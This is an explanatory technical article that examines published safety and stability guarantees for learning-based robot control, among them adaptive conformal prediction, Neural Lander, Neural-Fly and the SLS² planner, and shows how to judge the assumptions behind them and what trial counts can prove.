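Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts an error bound after every measurement. Let α be the target miss rate and α_k the level that the method uses at step k. The bound is the value that a share 1 − α_k of past errors did not exceed. After each step, the method sets

α_{k+1} = α_k + η(α − e_k),

where η is the step size and e_k is 1 if the new error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the bound, and every other step raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the bound. The method doesn't need exchangeable data or any limit on how quickly the dynamics change.

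*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the adaptive bound as the margin in a barrier condition. In 100 simulated runs with a cart and pole, adding this margin to the same controller raised the share of safe runs from 19 to 100 per cent. With a simulated drone, the share rose from 0 to 98 per cent. The tests provide little evidence about drift because the true dynamics never changed. The starting model had the wrong mass, and the wind depended only on the drone's position.

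Zhou and colleagues set the target miss rate to 2 per cent and treat it as a limit on the probability of failure at each step. The method guarantees only a long-run average. A common form of the guarantee limits the difference between the actual and target miss rates, in either direction, to

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT)

after T steps. With a starting level and target of 5 per cent, η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, this is 9.6 percentage points, so the formula allows a miss rate of up to 14.6 per cent.

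The formula is loose here because it also covers bounds that are too wide. Adding up the updates gives a more precise result:

number of misses = αT + (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / η.

Once the level reaches zero, the bound becomes infinite and the next error can't exceed it, so the level never falls below −0.0095. So 1,000 steps can include at most 50 + 5.95 misses, which rounds down to 55, or 5.5 per cent.

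All 55 misses can still occur in a row. If the first 945 steps have no misses, the level rises to about 0.52, and the bound then covers only 48 per cent of past errors. If the robot then picks up a load, the next 55 errors can all exceed the bound before it becomes infinite. At 100 steps a second, the robot moves for more than half a second without a valid bound, although the average miss rate is close to its target. A larger step size makes the bound react faster to a change, but also fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

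The safety result in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) explicitly assumes that the actual failure probability stays close to the target over time, which the long-run average doesn't ensure.

Even the limit of 55 misses depends on what the robot does when the bound is infinite. No command satisfies a barrier condition with an infinite margin, so the robot has to stop or switch to a backup controller. If the software replaces the infinite bound with the largest past error, misses can continue at every step and the long-run guarantee no longer holds.

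## Judging a published guarantee

A guarantee of stability may take up one line of an abstract, while the conditions for it are spread across a list of assumptions, a proof and an appendix about the experiments. A reader can find most of these conditions by asking six questions.

1. What does the theorem prove? The conclusion might be that a robot converges to a path, stays inside a tube or avoids an obstacle. It is often narrower than the paper's title.
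2. Does the result apply to the model or to the robot? A proof about the robot needs a bound on the model error, so the reader should find out where that bound comes from.
3. Which states and commands does the result cover, and for how long? A planner may run for a minute on a guarantee that covers half a second.
4. What does the probability range over? A figure of 95 per cent can refer to time steps, whole motions, calibration sets or robots.
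5. Which constants did the researchers know, which did they estimate, and which did they only assume to exist? A constant calculated from a simulator's equations isn't available for a real robot.
6. What ran on hardware? A test supports the guarantee only if it used the controller from the theorem.

### Neural Lander

A drone close to the ground gets extra lift from the air its rotors push against the surface. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict this force and other air forces missing from the standard flight equations. An expert pilot collected the data by flying a 1.47-kilogram drone for almost six minutes, at heights down to 5 centimetres. The network predicts the missing force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands, and the controller subtracts this prediction from the rotor force it commands.

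The subtraction is circular, because the predicted force depends on the motor commands that the controller is about to choose. The controller therefore puts its previous commands into the network, calculates new ones and repeats this at every time step. With the drone's state held fixed, the commands settle if

b · L < 1,

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and b is the largest factor by which the conversion from forces to motor commands can magnify a change.

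Shi and colleagues keep L small with spectral normalization. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value. The ReLU functions between the layers never increase the distance between two inputs, so L is at most the product of these largest singular values. During training, the method rescales every matrix so that its largest singular value equals a chosen number. If that number is 2 and the network has five matrices, L can't exceed 2⁵ = 32.

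The theorem states that the drone's distance from its desired path converges exponentially to

ε_m / (Λ(K − Lρ)).

Here ε_m is the largest error in the predicted force, K and Λ are feedback gains, and ρ limits how much the commands change from one step to the next. If ε_m is 0.5 newtons, K = 5, Λ = 2 and Lρ = 1 in standard units, the limit is about 6 centimetres. The theorem concerns the real drone and holds with certainty, but it assumes that a separate controller tilts the drone as required.

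The theorem also assumes that the network's prediction error has a bound, ε_m, which Shi and colleagues don't measure. They cite research showing that neural networks generalise well to data that resemble their training data. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't give a value for ε_m in newtons. Spectral normalization doesn't give one either, because it limits how fast the prediction can change rather than how large its error can be. A network that always predicts zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero and satisfies the theorem, with ε_m equal to the entire missing force. The proof therefore guarantees that the network won't destabilise the drone, but not that it improves the landing.

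A second assumption is too strong as written. It limits the change in commands to ρ times the tracking error, so a drone that followed a curved path perfectly could never change its commands. Shi and colleagues' explanation supports a small constant limit c instead. With that limit the proof still works, and the final distance becomes (ε_m + Lc)/(ΛK).

Shi and colleagues demonstrated the improvement in flight tests, not in the theorem. They had the drone climb to 1 metre and land, and averaged ten trajectories. Their baseline was the same feedback controller with the predicted force set to zero. The baseline left a height error of 0.13 metres at landing, while Neural Lander brought the drone to the ground and reduced sideways drift by as much as 90 per cent. In another test, the drone followed an ellipse that passed close over a table, using a network trained on new data from around the table.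 The height error fell from 0.153 to 0.027 metres.

A baseline without any model of the missing force is easy to beat, but Shi and colleagues also tried simpler models. A linear model reduced the height error, though not enough to land the drone. They also report that a network without spectral normalization could produce unexpected commands and crash the drone, but they don't say how often. This is direct evidence that limiting L matters in practice. However, the limit also makes the network less accurate at the edge of the table, where the extra lift changes abruptly. The network has to smooth out the change, and ε_m has to be large enough to cover the difference.

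### Later drones

The same approach works for drones that disturb each other's air. *Neural-Swarm* (2020) reports at least halving the worst height error in close formation flight, and *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) reduced the worst tracking error by up to a factor of three for groups of different types of drones.

*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) added adaptation. A network trained on 12 minutes of flight in six constant winds outputs a set of basic force patterns, and the controller adjusts their weights during flight. Two of the baselines, INDI and L1 adaptive control, estimate the missing force from the drone's recent motion without a learned model. The table shows the root-mean-square position error in centimetres over six laps of a figure of eight in a wind tunnel.

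| Wind (metres per second) | Tracking controller without adaptation | INDI | L1 | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 4.2 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 8.5 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 5.8 |
| 12.1 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 22.7 | 9.4 |
| Varying between 6.1 and 10.9 | 31.2 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 7.6 |

The training winds reached only 6.1 metres per second, so the last three rows cover winds stronger than any in the training data. Neural-Fly had the smallest error at every wind speed, but its advantage over INDI shrank from 56 per cent in still air to 12 per cent in the strongest wind. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and a gentle breeze, its average error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice that in the tunnel at a similar wind speed. O'Connell and colleagues attribute the difference to less precise position estimates.

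Their theorem again gives a limit on the final position error. The limit grows with the measurement noise, how fast the wind changes, and the part of the force that no weighting of the patterns can reproduce. This last part plays the role of ε_m, and the theorem takes it as given. The limit also contains a term from the rule that pulls the weights towards zero, so it stays positive even with a perfect network in a steady wind.

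*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (Hsieh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports hardware tests but no stability theorem. The team flew one 36-gram drone in the downwash of another. Their learned force depends only on positions and velocities, so the controller can calculate the thrust directly, without Neural Lander's circular step. They trained the network on 28 seconds of flight and made 60 test runs, five for each combination of controller and distance between the drones. Their own controller had an average error of 5 centimetres and a largest vertical error of 10 centimetres.

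The abstract reports a 31 per cent improvement over a controller without an airflow model. In the detailed results for the main controller, a physics formula reduces the error by 24 per cent and the network reduces the remaining error by 29 per cent, for a total reduction of about 46 per cent. In a demonstration flight, the drones came within 10 centimetres of each other vertically, a gap no larger than the largest vertical error in the repeated runs. Hsieh and colleagues suggest combining their method with online estimation of the disturbance, which they developed for formation flight in 2025.

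Two other papers report no flight tests. Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, use a Gaussian-process error bound to choose the gentlest feedback that keeps the tracking error below a required limit. If its constants are valid, the bound fills the gap that ε_m leaves, but they support the method with numerical results only. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) reports that a learned correction reduces the position error in wind by 44 to 48 per cent, and lists flight tests as a next step.

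### SLS²

*Pixels to Proofs*, by Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, introduced SLS² in June 2026 as a planner for robots that have only camera images. Unlike Neural Lander, SLS² calculates its error bound from data.

An encoder network compresses each image into 5 or 12 numbers, depending on the task. These numbers and their changes since the previous image make up the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's command. Nath and colleagues compare these predictions with recorded motions and use conformal prediction to calculate an ellipsoid that should contain a new prediction error with a chosen probability. They divide the plan's permitted failure probability δ evenly among its T steps.

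The planner also has to recognise danger in the latent state, where an obstacle has no obvious shape, so Nath and colleagues train a classifier on simulated images they labelled safe or unsafe. They then make its threshold stricter until it catches a chosen share of unsafe images kept out of training.

At every step, SLS² optimises the plan and the feedback together around a linear approximation, as Fang and colleagues do. This method is called system level synthesis. The deviation of the latent state s from its planned value ζ at step k is

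s_k − ζ_k = Σ Φ_{k,j} w_j,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps j. The vector w_j is the prediction error at step j, scaled to a length of at most 1, and the matrix Φ_{k,j} gives its effect at step k. All the deviations that this formula permits form the tube. The planner keeps the tube on the safe side of the classifier and inside a region that covers 90 per cent of the calibration states. The robot executes the first command, takes a new image and plans again.

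The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state and the commands stay inside their tubes for all T steps.

Nath and colleagues tested safety on three simulated tasks, with 35 random combinations of start and goal for each. A two-joint arm had to keep one joint out of a forbidden range of angles. In the cube task, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres. In the rope task, two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of trials without a violation.

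| Method | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94.29 | 100 |
| Same planner without tubes | 100 | 30.56 | 69.44 |
| Safety filter based on reachability | 100 | 0 | 37.14 |
| Penalty for leaving familiar safe states | 0 | 0 | 57.15 |
| Planner without safety constraints | 0 | 0 | 54.29 |

The most informative comparison is with the same planner without tubes, because it uses the same model, classifier and settings as SLS². The tubes made a large difference for the cube and the rope but none for the two-joint arm, where the classifier alone was enough. SLS² was both safe and successful in 100, 94.29 and 88.57 per cent of trials on the three tasks. The percentages for the planner without tubes correspond to 36 trials instead of 35, which hardly affects the comparison.

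Nath and colleagues also used two real KUKA arms to stretch a rope and move it forward, guided only by camera images. This test used the planner without tubes and had no obstacle, so it supports the learned model but not the safety guarantee. Calculation time would also be a problem on hardware, because a moving arm can't pause for the planner as a simulator can. SLS² needed 0.65 seconds per step for the simulated rope on a powerful graphics processor, while the training recordings have a step every 0.05 seconds.

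### What the SLS² theorem assumes

The theorem requires the errors during operation to be exchangeable with the calibration errors. In the main text, Nath and colleagues describe the calibration data as held out from the recordings. In the appendix, they add that the data come from the same expert demonstrations they used to train the model. If the model had trained on the calibration transitions, its errors on them would be misleadingly small.

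Even with separate transitions, SLS² moves the robot differently from the expert. Nath and colleagues note that the trained model tends to lift the cube, and the planner without constraints broke the height limit in every trial. SLS² has to keep the cube low, so it probably reaches states that are rare in the demonstrations. Restricting SLS² to familiar states reduces this problem but doesn't make the errors exchangeable.

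The linear approximation leaves a gap in the proof. If f̂ is the prediction network, u the real command and v the planned one, the exact relation is

f̂(s, u) − f̂(ζ, v) = A(s − ζ) + B(u − v) + remainder,

where A and B contain the network's slopes at the planned state. The theorem assumes that the feedback works for the equation without the remainder. The proof in the appendix then treats the real motion as if it followed that equation, which is true only if the network is linear.

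For example, suppose a deviation x becomes 0.5x + x² + e at the next step, where the error e is at most 0.05. The linear approximation drops x² and gives a tube that never grows wider than 0.1. If e is always 0.05, the real deviation is 0.078 after two steps, already outside the tube's bound of 0.075, and it reaches 0.13 after ten.

Earlier versions of the method included the remainder. *Robust Nonlinear Optimal Control via System Level Synthesis* (2023) bounds it using the largest curvature of the dynamics and adjusts this bound together with the plan. *Robust Optimal Control for Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023) does the same when some physical parameters are unknown. Srinivasan and colleagues, in the direct predecessor of SLS², include a linearisation term in their safety constraints but leave it out of their software because they consider it "small in practice".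 SLS² has no such term in its theorem, proof or constraints. The term may well be small for short plans with narrow tubes, but when Fang and colleagues omitted it, some simulated motions left their tubes.

The planner evaluates the error ellipsoid at the planned state, but the error occurs at the real one, so the theorem also assumes that the ellipsoid at the planned state is large enough for both. This assumption holds automatically for the cube and the rope, because Nath and colleagues use one fixed ellipsoid for all states. For the two-joint arm, a network predicts the ellipsoid's shape, so the assumption could fail.

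Staying inside the tube makes the robot safe only if the classifier is right. Calibration limits the share of unsafe images that the classifier misses, provided that future unsafe images resemble the calibration images. But a planner searches for states that reach the goal and pass the classifier, so it can favor unsafe states that the classifier wrongly accepts, just as it can exploit errors in a dynamics model. The theorem's 1 − δ doesn't include the classifier's failure probability, so it is not a probability of physical safety.

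The guarantee also covers only a short time. The tubes span ten steps (half a second at the recording rate) for the cube and the rope, and five steps (a tenth of a second) for the two-joint arm. Because the robot replans at every step, a complete task depends on the first step of many plans. Srinivasan and colleagues treat this case separately, adding up the failure probabilities of those first steps.

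For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted miss rate to 40 per cent. If this figure covers a whole ten-step tube, the miss rate is 4 per cent per step, and the sum reaches 100 per cent after 25 steps. The rope recordings last about 80 steps on average, so adding up the probabilities gives no guarantee for a complete motion of that length. The result of 35 safe trials is therefore much better than the theorem requires, and the evidence for the planner's safety has to come from those trials.

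### What a number of trials can prove

A robot that fails once in 20 trials on average still has a 17 per cent chance of completing 35 independent trials without a failure. The calculation that required 59 calibration motions also gives the safety rate p that a perfect record supports at 95 per cent confidence:

p³⁵ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/35) ≈ 0.918.

The two perfect scores of SLS² thus each support a safety rate above about 92 per cent. The cube result, 33 safe trials out of 35, supports only a rate above 83 per cent.

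| Safe trials | Safety rate supported at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 74.1% |
| 33 of 35 | 83.1% |
| 35 of 35 | 91.8% |
| 299 of 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 of 2,995 | 99.9% |

For large n, no failures in n trials rules out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. This upper bound rises to 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

The calculation requires independent trials under the conditions of use. In the SLS² tests, only the start and the goal varied within each task, so the 92 per cent figure applies to new starts and goals in the same simulator, with the same obstacle and trained networks. The calculation also requires the researchers to fix the planner's settings before the counted trials, because adjusting a planner until it passes 35 particular trials gives little evidence about how it will do on the next one.

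Showing convincingly that one method is safer than another can take far fewer trials than showing that a method has a high safety rate. On the rope task, SLS² had no violations in 35 trials and the same planner without tubes had 11 in 36. If the tubes made no difference, all 11 violations would occur with the planner without tubes in only about one in 4,000 such experiments. By contrast, Srinivasan and colleagues report that their method succeeded in 8 of 10 simulated quadcopter flights and a planner without safety margins in 4 of 10. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time.
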